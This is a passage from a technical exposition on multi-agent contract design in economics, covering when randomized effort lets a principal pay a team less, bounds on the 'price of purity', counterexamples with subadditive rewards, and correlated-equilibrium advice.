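(360q − 160q²) · (1 − 2/(180 − 160q)).

| Probability of working, q | Expected marginal contribution | Share for each agent | Expected reward | Expected pay, total | Profit |
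|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1/20 | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| 0.95 | 28 | 1/28 | 197.6 | 14.1 | 183.5 |
| 0.92 | 32.8 | 1/32.8 | 195.8 | 11.9 | 183.8 |
| 0.9 | 36 | 1/36 | 194.4 | 10.8 | 183.6 |
| 0.8 | 52 | 1/52 | 185.6 | 7.1 | 178.5 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1/100 | 140 | 2.8 | 137.2 |

In *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems*, Dütting and colleagues use a probability of 0.9 to show that a mixed contract can beat every pure one. The best probability, q, is slightly higher. Profit is largest when m²(m − 1) = 32,400, where m is the expected marginal contribution. This gives m ≈ 32.2, q ≈ 0.924 and a profit of about 183.8, which is 2.1% more than the 180 from the best pure contract.

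When agents randomize, the principal gives up a little output for much cheaper incentives. With q = 0.9, each agent faces a 10% chance that the other shirks, in which case their own effort is worth 180 instead of 20. This unlikely case accounts for half of their expected marginal contribution of 36. Compared with certain effort, the expected reward falls by 5.6 but expected pay falls by 9.2, so expected profit rises by 3.6.

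When the agents randomize, each expects 4.5 after effort costs, half of the 9 they would expect if both worked for certain. Total welfare falls from 198 to 192.6, so the principal gains less than the agents lose.

In *Transparency in Team Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues show how to treat a mixed contract as a pure contract for an altered project, which gives another way to understand the gain. In the altered version of the running example, "working" means working with probability 0.9, at a cost of 0.9. One agent then earns 162 and two earn 194.4, so the second adds 32.4, and a share of 0.9/32.4 = 1/36 motivates each of them. The change cuts what each agent earns alone by 10%, but it cuts the overlap between them by 19%, from 160 to 129.6. The overlap is the amount by which two agents earn less together than the sum of what each earns alone. The principal was paying heavily for it because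 it makes each agent's effort hard to detect.

### Which project values favor mixing

Babaioff and colleagues found the first examples in OR projects with two identical agents whose effort costs 1. An agent's subtask succeeds with probability γ without effort and δ with effort. In both examples, each agent works with probability 0.92 under the mixed contract.

| | γ = 0.09, δ = 0.91, v = 348 | γ = 0.0001, δ = 0.9, v = 233 |
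|---|---|---|
| Profit, one agent works | 318.27 | 208.70 |
| Profit, both agents work | 318.30 | 208.67 |
| Profit, mixed contract | 324.28 | 213.57 |
| Gain over the best pure contract | 1.9% | 2.3% |

In the first example, each agent's bonus falls from 13.55 to 7.84, while the project's probability of success falls only from 0.992 to 0.976.

In both examples, the two pure contracts earn almost the same. This is no accident, because the ratio of the best mixed profit to the best pure profit always peaks at a value of v where the principal is indifferent between two pure teams. To see why, write each contract's profit as t(v − P), where t is the probability of success and P is the total bonus on success. The ratio of the mixed profit to the pure profit is then

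[t_mixed / t_pure] · [(v − P_mixed) / (v − P_pure)].

As v rises, this ratio rises if the mixed contract has the larger total bonus and falls if it has the smaller one. Unless the bonuses are equal, moving v in one direction therefore raises the ratio until the best pure team changes. Choosing a new mixture as v changes can only raise the ratio further. The peak also can't be at a very low v, where nobody works, or at a very high v, where everybody works for certain. Babaioff and colleagues also show that for two substitute agents with equal costs, the peak is at the value of v where the best pure team switches to both agents.

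The running example shows the pattern if the probabilities of success stay fixed at 0, 8/9 and 80/81 while v varies:

| Value of success, v | Best pure team | Best pure profit | Best q if both agents randomize | Profit from randomizing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One agent | 87.9 | 0.87 | 85.4 | −2.8% |
| 150 | One agent | 132.3 | 0.90 | 133.2 | +0.7% |
| 192.4 | One or both | 170.0 | 0.92 | 174.0 | +2.4% |
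| 202.5 | Both | 180.0 | 0.92 | 183.8 | +2.1% |
| 300 | Both | 276.3 | 0.95 | 278.6 | +0.8% |
| 500 | Both | 473.8 | 0.98 | 474.5 | +0.15% |

When v is below about 138, the principal does best with one agent who works for certain. At that value, the best contract switches to two agents who each work with probability 0.9. This probability then rises with v, and both agents work for certain once v reaches about 830.

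Babaioff and colleagues described the range of parameters in which mixing beats pure strategies as "quite restricted". In this project the range of v is wide, but the gain from mixing exceeds 1% only when v is between about 157 and 280. Luck can shrink both the range and the gain. In the OR project from the opening section, where idle agents succeed a quarter of the time and working agents three quarters of the time, mixing is better only when v is between about 101 and 136, and the gain never exceeds about 0.25%.

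### Why mixing never helps with complements

When agents are complements, a colleague who might shirk makes an agent's effort less valuable, so the agent needs more pay when colleagues randomize. The principal can improve on any mixed contract by getting every agent who sometimes works to work with certainty. Babaioff and colleagues proved this for any number of agents, whatever their costs. Let S be the set of agents who work with positive probability, and suppose the shares add to at most 1, since otherwise the principal earns nothing.

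1. Each agent in S is willing to work, so their share times their expected marginal contribution is at least their cost.
2. That expected marginal contribution is an average over groups drawn from the rest of S. With complements, no such group makes the agent's work more valuable than the whole of the rest of S does.
3. If everyone else in S works for certain, each agent's existing share is therefore still enough, and the principal may be able to reduce it. Agents outside S get no share and shirk.
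4. The expected reward is at least as high as before, and the principal keeps at least as large a fraction of it. Profit is therefore no lower.

If extra effort always makes success more likely, as Babaioff and colleagues assume, the reward strictly rises in step 4 and a mixed contract is never optimal.

The proof also covers additive rewards, which satisfy the definition of complements. An agent's contribution then doesn't depend on colleagues' effort, so their shirking cannot make the agent cheaper to motivate.

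### Why other projects can gain

An AND project has complements whatever its probabilities. Babaioff and colleagues proved that AND is the only rule for combining independent subtasks under which mixed contracts never earn more than pure ones, for all probabilities. If success in more subtasks never hurts, the subtasks matter, and the rule is something other than requiring all of them to succeed, then for some choice of γ and δ for each agent, a mixed contract earns over 2.33% more than the best pure one.

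The proof uses the fact that any such rule contains an OR of two subtasks, which is also why free labor can be harmful. To find the OR, the proof picks a subtask i that matters and compares the rule that remains if i fails with the one that remains if i succeeds. If either remaining rule still matters and is not an AND, the proof repeats the search inside it. Otherwise, both are ANDs, and the project must need some subtask j when i fails but not when i succeeds. If all the other subtasks succeed, success in either i or j is enough.

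The next step is to choose probabilities so that the rest of the project hardly matters. In a project that needs a majority of three subtasks, agents 1 and 2 face an OR once subtask 3 has succeeded. Let subtask 3 succeed with probability 0.998 if agent 3 shirks and 0.999 if he works. His effort adds at most 0.001 to the project's chance of success, so motivating it would take a bonus of at least 1,000. With v = 233, the principal lets agent 3 shirk and has almost exactly the earlier OR project with γ = 0.0001 and δ = 0.9. Moving agent 3's two probabilities closer to 1 makes the match as close as the proof requires.

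This construction shows only that suitable probabilities exist, and a project in which one agent hardly matters is not very natural. But mixing can also help in a majority project with three identical agents. In the earlier example, each subtask succeeds with probability 0.9 if its agent works and 0.1 otherwise, and effort costs 1. At v = 123, the principal earns about 99.3 by motivating either two agents or all three. If all three instead work with probability 0.94, the bonus each needs falls from 6.94, the amount required when all three always work, to 4.96, and profit rises 2.4% to 101.7. The agents in this project are neither complements nor substitutes overall, but when two are likely to succeed, the third serves mostly as a backup.

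### Sharing the randomness equally

The calculations for two agents assumed that both work with the same probability. Babaioff and colleagues justified this assumption for OR projects with identical agents. They proved that in the best contract, either no agent randomizes, or at least two agents work with the same probability strictly between 0 and 1 and the rest shirk.

A short argument shows why. Let φ_i be the probability that agent i's subtask fails, and Φ the probability that every subtask fails. Agent i's effort matters only if all the other subtasks fail, which happens with probability Φ/φ_i. The bonus that agent i needs is therefore

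cφ_i / [(δ − γ)Φ].

For a given probability that the project fails, the total bonus is proportional to the sum of the φ_i over the paid agents. The product of these φ_i is fixed, so their sum is smallest when they are all equal. The principal should therefore give all the paid agents the same probability of working. If only one agent is paid, that agent should work for certain.

In the running example, suppose agent 1 always works and agent 2 works with probability 0.8. The expected reward is 196. Agent 1 needs a share of only 1/52, because agent 2 sometimes shirks, but agent 2 needs the full 1/20, so the principal earns 182.4. If both agents work with probability 0.923, the expected reward is also 196, but each needs a share of about 1/32.2 and the principal earns 183.8. Even the unequal contract earns the principal more than the best pure one, so a principal who can rely on only one agent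 to randomize still gets most of the gain.

The same reasoning applies to any two identical substitutes, whether or not they form an OR project. When agents differ in cost or ability, equal probabilities are generally not best, so the principal has to search over each agent's probability separately.

### A test for a given project

A designer can use the following steps to decide whether mixing is worth considering.

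1. **Look for a reason to stop.** If the agents are complements, use a pure contract. If they are substitutes, calculate the lowest share that each could ever need, c_i / [f({i}) − f(∅)]. If every pair of these shares adds up to at least 1, the principal can't profitably motivate two agents even part of the time. This rules out mixing in Feldman's example with rewards of 0.5 and 0.75 and costs of 0.25, because each agent would need at least half of the reward.

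2. **Find the best pure team.** Calculate its profit, and also the profits of the closest alternatives, especially larger teams. The case for mixing is usually best when two teams are almost tied.

3. **Try a small reduction in effort.** Start with a team S in which everyone works for the cheapest share. Each member is already indifferent between working and shirking, so agent j will accept a slightly lower probability of working for the same share. Let m_i be agent i's marginal contribution to the rest of S, and let D_ij be the amount by which it rises if j shirks. For each small unit of probability that j gives up, the principal loses (1 − Σα_i) · m_j in reward and saves f(S) · Σ α_i D_ij / m_i in pay, where the second sum runs over everyone in S except j. If the saving is larger, some mixture beats having all of S work for certain.

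4. **Find the best mixture and compare profits.** A mixture that beats one pure team may still lose to another, so compare it with the best pure contract overall.

In the running example, the reduction in step 3 costs the principal 0.9 × 20 = 18 and saves 200 × (1/20) × (160/20) = 80. Since the best pure team has both agents, this is enough to prove that mixing helps. As v changes, the saving stays at 80 while the cost is 8v/81 − 2, so certain effort becomes the better choice when v reaches about 830.

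The designer can be misled by applying Step 3 only to the best pure team. At v = 150, that team has one member, so there are no colleagues whose pay could fall. Yet the two-agent team passes the test, and its best mixture earns more than the single agent. At v = 100, the two-agent team passes again, but its best mixture earns less than one agent working for certain.

For two identical substitutes, step 4 needs only one equation. Let a be what the first worker adds to the reward, b what the second adds, and c the cost of effort. The best expected marginal contribution m solves

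m²(m − c) = c · [a² + f(∅) · (a − b)].

If m is between b and a, each agent should work with probability (a − m)/(a − b), provided that this yields more profit than using a single agent. If m is b or less, having both agents work for certain is at least as good as having them randomize. In the earlier OR project with γ = 0.09 and v = 348, a is 259.7, b is 25.7 and f(∅) is 59.8, which gives m ≈ 43.7 and a probability of 0.92.

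A designer should also express the gain in money before choosing a mixed contract. This gain is 3.8 in the running example, and it depends on both agents randomizing at almost exactly the intended rate, although neither has a positive reason to do so.

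## Bounding what randomized effort can add

None of the mixed contracts in the previous section earned more than about 2.4% above the best pure one. But those examples were small and mostly symmetric, and other projects might gain far more. With an upper bound on the gain for a whole class of projects, a principal would know how much mixing could add before anyone searches for the best mixture.

These limits apply to the price of purity, which is the largest ratio, over all v, of the best profit with mixed strategies to the best profit with pure strategies. This ratio is never below 1, because agents who may randomize can also work or shirk with certainty. It is about 1.024 in the running example.

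### The limits of 2010

The price of purity is at most the reward when everyone works divided by the reward when nobody does. This is because the principal can never earn more than the first reward and can always earn the second by paying nobody. For the two-agent OR project in the opening section, the bound is 15/7, or about 2.14. The bound is too large to be useful if an idle team almost never succeeds.

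Babaioff and colleagues found better limits from the fact that randomizing never cuts an agent's pay below the lowest level that a definite team would require. Suppose the best mixed contract pays the agents in a set S. The proof looks for a pure team, drawn from S, with two properties:

1. The team's probability of success is at least 1/|S| of the probability when everyone in S works.
2. Each member contributes at least as much to this team as they could to any other team drawn from S.

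The second property implies that no member needs a larger bonus under the pure contract than under the mixed one, so the principal keeps at least as much from each success. The first implies that the probability of success under the pure contract is at least 1/|S| of that under the mixed one. The principal therefore earns at most |S| times as much from the mixed contract as from the pure one, and |S| is at most n.

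When agents are substitutes, the right team is the single member of S who is most likely to succeed alone. In a symmetric project, where only the number of workers matters, the right team has the size at which the last worker adds most.

With two agents, the limit on the gain from mixing falls to a factor of 2. If the agents are complements, mixing adds nothing. If they are substitutes, having the better agent work alone requires no more pay than the mixture, so the gain is at most the ratio of the pair's reward to the better agent's. That ratio can't exceed 2, because otherwise the second agent would add more to the pair's reward than the better agent produces alone, and the two would be complements.

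For two identical agents whose efforts are substitutes, the limit is 3/2. The ratio of rewards gets close to 2 only if the second agent adds almost as much as the first and an idle team earns almost nothing. But then each agent's contribution hardly depends on what the other does, so randomizing saves little pay. The proof of the 3/2 limit combines these two effects.

| Project, with equal costs | Price of purity is at most |
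|---|---|
| Complements | 1 |
| Symmetric project with n agents | n |
| n substitutes | n |
| Any two agents | 2 |
| Two identical agents | 1.5 |
| OR project with n identical agents | [1 − (1 − δ)^n] / δ |
| The same, with δ = 1 − γ | 2/√3, or about 1.1547 |

Both limits for OR projects come from a more general one. When agents are substitutes with equal costs, the price of purity is at most the full team's reward divided by the best single agent's. In the running example, this limit is 200/180, or about 1.11. For OR projects with δ = 1 − γ, the ratio is highest with two agents and δ = 0.73. It falls as the team grows, because with many agents who may succeed by luck, the project nearly always succeeds even if only one works. With δ = 3/4, the limit is 1.154 for two agents, 1.085 for five and 1.019 for ten.

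Even these limits are well above the gains that Babaioff and colleagues found. The highest ratios in their simulations were 1.0233 and 1.0187, from the two OR examples in the previous section.

For two identical workers who are substitutes, on a team that earns nothing when both are idle, the previous section's equation for the best mixture gives the exact maximum. This is about 1.024, slightly above the highest figure from the simulations, and it occurs when the first worker adds about eight times as much as the second. In the running example the first worker adds nine times as much, so that project is close to the most favorable possible for randomized effort by such a pair.

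### The conjecture

Babaioff and colleagues doubted that the bound of n was tight. They conjectured that "there exists a universal constant C that bounds the POP for any technology", where POP is the price of purity and a technology is a table of success probabilities together with the agents' costs.

Their paper assumes equal costs unless otherwise stated, and the conjecture includes no exception. As written, it therefore covers every project in which all agents have the same cost, whether the agents are substitutes, complements or neither. Their simulations also seemed to indicate that no project gains more than an OR project with two agents of different ability.

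The question stayed open for 15 years. As Feldman notes in her survey, work on contracts for several agents dealt mainly with pure equilibria.

### A constant limit for substitutes and XOS rewards

In 2025, Dütting and colleagues proved a constant bound for all XOS rewards, a class that includes all substitutes. For any mixed contract, some pure contract earns at least 1/112 of its profit. The bound holds even when costs differ and agents have many possible actions, and it also applies if the agents coordinate through private advice.

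The proof turns a mixed equilibrium into a pure one with the help of the quantity

Φ(S) = f(S) − Σ c(S_i)/α_i,

where S is the set of actions that the agents take and c(S_i) is the cost of agent i's part of it. This is the quantity from the opening section, known as a potential function, extended to agents with several actions. It rises whenever an agent gains by switching, so a set of actions with the highest possible Φ must be a pure equilibrium.

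The central lemma says what happens when the principal raises some of the shares. Start from any mixed contract, and let W be the random set of agents who work. Choose a group G of agents and a factor γ greater than 1. Multiply the shares of everyone in G by γ and give everyone else nothing. The new contract then has a pure equilibrium with a reward of at least

(1 − 1/γ) × the expected reward from the members of G who work in W.

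For agents who can only work or shirk, the proof has five steps.

1. In the mixed equilibrium, no agent would rather drop out. Each agent's expected contribution is therefore at least their expected cost divided by their share.
2. With XOS rewards, the contributions of the workers in G add up to at most what those workers would earn without anyone else. To see this, take the additive plan that gives the reward of W. If one worker leaves, the others can still follow that plan, so the worker's contribution is at most their value in the plan. Those values add up to no more than the reward of the group.
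3. By steps 1 and 2, the workers in G have an expected Φ of at least zero at the original shares.
4. Multiplying the shares by γ divides the cost terms in Φ by γ. The expected Φ is now at least (1 − 1/γ) times the group's expected reward.
5. Some set of workers must have a Φ at least as high as this average. The set with the highest Φ is a pure equilibrium, and its reward is at least its Φ.

In the running example, the mixed contract gives each agent a share of 1/36, and each works with probability 0.9. Doubling both shares to 1/18 makes Φ equal to 0 if nobody works, 162 if one agent works and 164 if both do. Both working maximizes Φ, so it is an equilibrium, with a reward of 200. The lemma guarantees only half of the mixed contract's expected reward of 194.4, or 97.2.

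### The three cases

The principal can't always double everyone's share, because the shares may already add up to more than half of the reward. The proof therefore leaves out some agents before raising the others' shares. Which agents it leaves out depends on whether one agent has a share α above 3/4.

- One agent has such a share and earns nearly all of the reward. Precisely, 1 − α times this agent's expected reward alone is at least four times what the others are expected to earn without them. The agent alone then accounts for at least 16/17 of the expected reward. The principal motivates only this agent, with a share halfway between α and 1. That halves the fraction the principal keeps, and the reward falls to no less than half of what the agent was expected to earn alone. The pure contract earns at least 1/2 × 1/2 × 16/17 = 4/17 of the mixed profit.
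- One agent has such a share but the others earn too much to ignore. The principal drops the expensive agent and doubles the other shares, which then add up to at most 1/2. By the lemma, the reward is at least half of what the others were expected to earn, and the principal keeps at least half of that. The mixed profit was at most five times the others' expected reward, so the pure contract earns at least 1/20 of it.
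- Nobody has a share above 3/4. The principal can then split the agents into two groups whose shares each add up to at most 3/4. The better group earns at least half of the expected reward. Raising its shares by a factor of 7/6 brings their total to at most 7/8, so the principal keeps at least 1/8. By the lemma, the reward is at least 1/7 of the group's. Multiplying the three fractions gives 1/112.

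The first case raises the expensive agent's share, which is unnecessary if agents can only work or shirk. The expensive agent is then willing to work alone for the original share, and the pure contract earns at least 16/17 of the mixed profit. Raising the share matters when an agent has several actions and might choose a different one without colleagues.

Dütting and colleagues assume that an idle team earns nothing. For substitutes, every step of the proof still holds if an idle team earns something, so the theorem also covers the success probabilities of the 2010 model.

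### How much room the theorem leaves

A factor of 112 would allow a pure contract to earn less than 1% of what a mixed one earns, but in the best example with substitutes, the mixed contract earns only 2.4% more. Part of this gap comes from the constants chosen in the proof. If the dividing line is 2/3 instead of 3/4 and the shares in the last case rise by 22% instead of 17%, the same argument gives a factor of about 60.

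For a team of n agents whose efforts are substitutes and whose costs are equal, the 2010 limit of n is tighter than the published constant when n is less than 112. The limit of n also holds for unequal costs if an idle team earns nothing, because the price of purity is at most the price of unaccountability, which in that case is at most n. For five agents, the general results therefore show only that mixing can multiply the principal's profit by at most five.

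The lemma gives a more useful bound if the mixed contract pays out a modest part of the reward. Let A be the sum of that contract's shares. If we keep all the agents and multiply every share by 1/√A, the new shares add up to √A, and the reward is at least 1 − √A times the old one. The principal's profit is then at least (1 − √A)² times the old expected reward, compared with 1 − A times that reward under the mixed contract. The mixed contract therefore earns at most (1 + √A)/(1 − √A) times as much as the best pure one.

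| Total share paid to agents in the mixed contract | Mixed profit is at most this multiple of the best pure profit |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 |
| 5.6% (running example) | 1.6 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 50% | 5.8 |
| 90% | 38 |

The constant of 112 is the tighter bound only when the agents receive more than about 96% of the reward. A principal who would never promise the team more than a quarter of the reward can at most triple its profit by mixing, regardless of the number of agents.

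### A subadditive team whose gain keeps growing

The theorem doesn't extend to subadditive rewards. Dütting and colleagues constructed a team in which the gain from mixing grows without limit as the team gets larger. The team has two groups of n ordinary agents and two special agents, x and y. Effort costs each ordinary agent 2/(3n) and costs x and y nothing.

If all the ordinary agents work, what each ordinary agent adds depends on how many of x and y also work. In the table, r = (2n − 1)/√n, which is close to 2√n.

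| How many of x and y work | Expected reward | Each agent in the first half adds | Each agent in the second half adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 + r | 1 | 2 |
| One | 6 + r | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 7 + r | 1 | 2 |

In a pure contract, half of the ordinary agents always add 1 each and the other half always add 2 each. Each agent in the first half needs a share of 2/(3n), and each agent in the second half needs 1/(3n). These shares add up to 2/3 for the first half and 1/3 for the second, so together the two halves take the whole reward.

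Smaller teams don't earn the principal more. If between 2 and 2n − 2 ordinary agents work, each adds only 1/√n, so paying about 1.5√n of them would use up the whole reward. Dütting and colleagues show that no pure contract earns the principal more than 6.5. For all but very small n, the exact maximum is 5, which the principal gets by having x and y work unpaid while everyone else stays idle.

Now suppose x and y each work with probability 1/2, which they are willing to do for a share of zero. An ordinary agent then adds 1 or 2 with equal probability, an average of 1.5, and needs a share of 4/(9n). The 2n shares add up to 8/9, so the principal keeps 1/9 of an expected reward of 5.75 + r.

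The gain arises because the required share is inversely proportional to an agent's contribution. For contributions of 1 and 2, the average of 1/1 and 1/2 is 3/4, but one over the average contribution is 2/3. With definite effort, the principal pays according to the first figure, because half of the agents know their contribution is low. When x and y randomize, every agent faces the average contribution, and the total pay falls from the whole reward to 8/9 of it.

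| n | Ordinary and special agents | Profit from the mixed contract | Best pure profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 202 | 2.9 | 5 |
| 387 | 776 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 697 | 1,396 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 20,002 | 22.9 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,002 | 222.9 | 5 |

The mixed contract exceeds the proven limit of 6.5 when n reaches 697, and it beats the actual best pure contract from n = 387. With n = 10,000, it earns more than four times as much. The results for this team therefore don't show how much a firm with ten or fifty employees could gain.

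Step 2 of the lemma's proof fails here. When all the ordinary agents work, their contributions add up to 3n, but the whole reward is only about 2√n. For n = 10,000, the contributions add up to 30,000 and the reward is about 200. XOS rewards rule out this mismatch, but subadditive rewards allow it because they limit what groups earn together and not what the team loses when one member leaves.

### Why the gain can't grow faster than √n

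Dütting and colleagues could show only that the gain for subadditive rewards is at most proportional to the number of agents. Ezra and colleagues have since proved that it is at most proportional to the square root of that number, so the example has the fastest possible growth. In outline, for a team of n agents who can only work or shirk, none of whom has a share above 1/2:

1. With subadditive rewards, an agent never adds more to a team than they would earn alone. An agent who is willing to work therefore has a cost of at most their share times what they would earn alone.
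2. If one agent alone would earn a large enough fraction of the team's reward, on the order of 1/√n, the principal motivates only that agent and keeps at least half of the result.
3. Otherwise, every agent would earn little alone. Since the shares add up to at most 1, the total cost is at most the largest amount that any one agent would earn alone, and so it is also small.
4. The principal divides the agents into about √n groups of about √n members, chooses one group and offers each member a share of 1/(4√n). The group receives about a quarter of the reward in total. The rewards of the separate groups add up to at least the whole team's, so at least one group earns about 1/√n of it. Costs are low enough for that group to have a pure equilibrium with a reward of this order.

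An agent with a share above 1/2 is a separate case. Either that agent alone earns the principal enough, or the argument applies to the other agents.

### Four agents and the golden ratio

If rewards don't have to be subadditive, four agents are enough for an infinite price of purity. In another example from Dütting and colleagues, agents 1 and 2 each have an effort cost of 1, while agents 3 and 4 are helpers whose effort costs nothing. Agents 1 and 2 together earn 2. Adding one or both helpers raises this to φ + 1, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. Agents 1 and 3 earn 1 without the others, as do agents 2 and 4. Any group containing none of these pairs earns nothing.

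| Who works | Expected reward | Share for agent 1 | Share for agent 2 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.618 | 0.382 | 0.618 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 2.618 | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0 |
| All four | 2.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 | −0.618 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | – | 1 | 0 |

The golden ratio makes the shares in the second and third rows add up to exactly 1. Helper 3 makes agent 1's effort more valuable and agent 2's less valuable, because agents 1 and 3 can earn something without agent 2. Helper 4 has the opposite effect.

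Suppose agents 1 and 2 always work and each helper works with probability 1 − φ/2, or about 0.19. Agents 1 and 2 then each add 2.0225 on average, slightly more than the 2 they add without helpers, so each needs a share of 0.4944. The principal keeps 1.1% of an expected reward of 2.21, or about 0.025. Since every pure contract earns zero or less, the ratio is infinite.

The mixed contract brings the principal only 4% of the available welfare, which is 0.618 when agents 1 and 2 and one helper work. The infinite ratio also depends on exact numbers. If all the rewards were 1% higher, the mixed contract would earn about 0.047, or 1.8 times the 0.026 from the best pure contract. If agents 1 and 2 had costs 1.2% higher than the principal believed, the shares needed for this mixed contract would exceed the whole reward.

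### What became of the conjecture

Dütting and colleagues describe the 2010 conjecture as a claim about substitutes. Their theorem proves this version and extends it to unequal costs and all XOS rewards. For complements, Babaioff and colleagues had already shown that the constant is 1.

Both counterexamples refute the conjecture if it is extended to every project and to agents with different costs. They use zero costs for convenience, but do not depend on them. In the four-agent team, let each helper's effort cost 0.001. A helper who works with probability 0.19 adds 0.5 on average and so needs a share of 0.002. The mixed contract still earns about 0.016. The pure contracts still earn nothing, since the added effort cost can only make them more expensive.

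The version that Babaioff and colleagues published covers every project but assumes equal costs. Neither counterexample contradicts it, since x, y and the helpers have lower costs than their colleagues. But the subadditive team refutes this version too if x and y have the same cost as everyone else, 2/(3n). When the ordinary agents work and x and y each work with probability 1/2, x and y also add 1.5 each on average. They therefore need the same share as the others, 4/(9n), and the total share rises only from 8/9 to 8/9 + 8/(9n).

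With n = 10,000, the mixed contract now earns 22.8 instead of 22.9, and no pure contract earns more than 5. The gain still grows like √n, so no universal constant bounds it even when all costs are equal. The 2010 model also requires that an idle team has some chance of success and that extra effort always helps. Adding a very small amount to the reward of an idle team, and another for each worker, meets both conditions and changes the profits by an arbitrarily small amount.

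Unless a symmetric project with equal costs has complements or XOS rewards, neither the 2010 paper nor the 2025 paper determines whether the limit of n can be replaced by a constant. The subadditive team doesn't settle the question, because its gain depends on two agents who change which half of their colleagues matters more, and in a symmetric project all colleagues matter equally.

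## Advising agents jointly and randomizing the pay

When agents randomize independently, they sometimes all shirk at once. In the running example, two agents who each work about 92% of the time both shirk about 0.6% of the time, and the project then earns nothing. A principal can prevent this by using a single lottery to decide who works and privately telling each agent whether to work.

Suppose the principal promises each agent a share of 3/140 and uses this lottery:

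| Advice | Probability | Reward if both obey |
|---|---|---|
| Both work | 5/7 | 200 |
| Only agent 1 works | 1/7 | 180 |
| Only agent 2 works | 1/7 | 180 |

An agent told to work can calculate that the other is working too with probability 5/6. The agent's effort therefore adds 5/6 × 20 + 1/6 × 180 = 46.7 on average. The agent's 3/140 share of that is 1, which equals the cost of effort, so the agent is willing to work. An agent told to shirk knows that the other is working, so effort would add only 20. The agent's share would be 0.43, less than the cost of effort, so the agent is willing to shirk.

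The expected reward is 194.3 and the principal keeps 186.0, compared with 183.8 from the best independent mixture and 180 from the best pure contract. An agent advised to work now has a 1 in 6 chance of being the only worker, more than twice the chance under independent mixing, so that agent is cheaper to motivate. If the value of success, v, falls from 202.5 to 192.4, the principal earns 170 whether one agent or both work for certain. Joint advice then adds about 3.7% to that profit, and independent mixing adds 2.4%.

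### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

The lottery above is a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A correlated equilibrium is a joint lottery over actions in which each agent, after hearing their own advice, prefers to follow it if the others follow theirs. A mixed Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the agents' actions are independent.

A *coarse* correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition. The lottery qualifies if each agent, before hearing any advice, expects to do at least as well by committing to obey it as by committing to any single action. An agent may still regret having committed to obey once the advice arrives.

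The two conditions can differ only if some agent has at least three options. When agents can only work or shirk, committing to always shirk changes what an agent does only when the advice is to work, so it benefits the agent exactly when disobeying that advice would. The same reasoning applies to committing to always work.

The coarse version matters because agents can arrive at it without an adviser. When they work under the same contract many times, each can gradually shift toward actions that would have given it a higher payoff in the past. Many simple learning rules guarantee that an agent's average payoff will eventually be almost as high as the best single action would have earned against the other agents' past actions. If every agent has this guarantee, the frequencies of their joint actions form an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. The agents' actions can be correlated because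 they all respond to the same past. But learning need not lead to the equilibrium that the principal prefers.

### What joint advice adds under fixed pay

Dütting and colleagues compared the best profit from each kind of equilibrium with the best pure profit, keeping the shares fixed and public:

| Rewards | Agents work or shirk | Agents have many actions |
|---|---|---|
| XOS, including substitutes | At most a constant factor | At most a constant factor |
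| Subadditive | Can grow with the team, at most in proportion to its size | The same |
| Complements | No gain | No gain from correlated equilibrium; unlimited gain from coarse correlated equilibrium |
| All others | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The constant for XOS rewards is 112, the same as for independent mixing. The proof requires only that no agent would rather drop out altogether, which is true in every coarse correlated equilibrium.

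When agents are complements and can only work or shirk, joint advice adds nothing, for the same reason that independent mixing doesn't. If everyone whom the principal ever advises to work did so at once, each would contribute at least as much as when following that advice under the lottery over advice. At the same shares, all are therefore willing to work for certain, and the reward is at least as high as under the lottery.

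With many actions, a similar argument works for correlated equilibrium. Let T be the set of all actions that the principal ever advises. Each agent found the advised actions worth taking when the others did no more than T. With complements, those actions are still worth taking when the others do all of T or more. So if everyone starts from T and agents improve their choices one at a time, they never need to drop an action in T. The process ends at a pure equilibrium that contains T and so earns the principal at least as much as the correlated equilibrium.

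This fails for coarse correlated equilibrium, because an agent may have committed to actions that are not worth their cost when the advice arrives. Dütting and colleagues give an example with two agents. Agent 1 has a cheap action, costing 0.75, and an expensive one, costing 8.5. Agent 2 has a single action, costing 0.25. The rewards are:

| Agent 1's actions | Agent 2 shirks | Agent 2 works |
|---|---|---|
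| None | 0 | 0 |
| Cheap only | 0 | 1 |
| Expensive only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 5.5 | 10 |

Only the full set of actions earns more than it costs. In a pure equilibrium, agent 1 must prefer taking both actions to taking the cheap one alone. The expensive action costs 8.5 and adds 9 to the reward, so agent 1 needs a share of at least 8.5/9 = 17/18. Agent 2's action costs 0.25 and adds 4.5, so agent 2 needs at least 0.25/4.5 = 1/18. These shares sum to 1, so the principal's profit is 0.

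Now let agent 1's share be 0.925, slightly less than 17/18, and keep agent 2's at 1/18. With probability 0.8 the principal advises all three actions, and with probability 0.2 it advises none. Before hearing the advice, agent 1 compares these plans:

| Agent 1's plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Obey | 0.8 × (9.25 − 9.25) = 0 |
| Never do anything | 0 |
| Always take the cheap action only | 0.8 × 0.925 − 0.75 = −0.01 |
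| Always take the expensive action only | 0.925 − 8.5 = −7.575 |
| Always take both | 0.8 × 9.25 + 0.2 × 5.09 − 9.25 = −0.83 |

No fixed action beats obeying. Agent 2 expects 11/45 from obeying, the same from always shirking and less from always working. The lottery is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, and the principal earns

(1 − 0.925 − 1/18) × 0.8 × 10 = 7/45, or about 0.16.

But agent 1 would disobey the advice to take both actions, because that advice reveals that agent 2 is working. Obeying then gives agent 1 a payoff of 0, while taking only the cheap action gives 0.925 − 0.75 = 0.175. Committing to the cheap action before hearing the advice looks unattractive only because agent 1 would also incur its cost of 0.75 in the 20% of cases when agent 2 is idle.

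A principal could collect the 7/45 only if agent 1 gave up the choice of action beforehand, for example by letting a machine carry out the advice. Learning agents could conceivably settle into this pattern, but only if agent 1 never noticed that it lost money on the days it took the expensive action. The gain is therefore a poor basis for a contract with agents who think about their advice.

### Drawing the payments by lot

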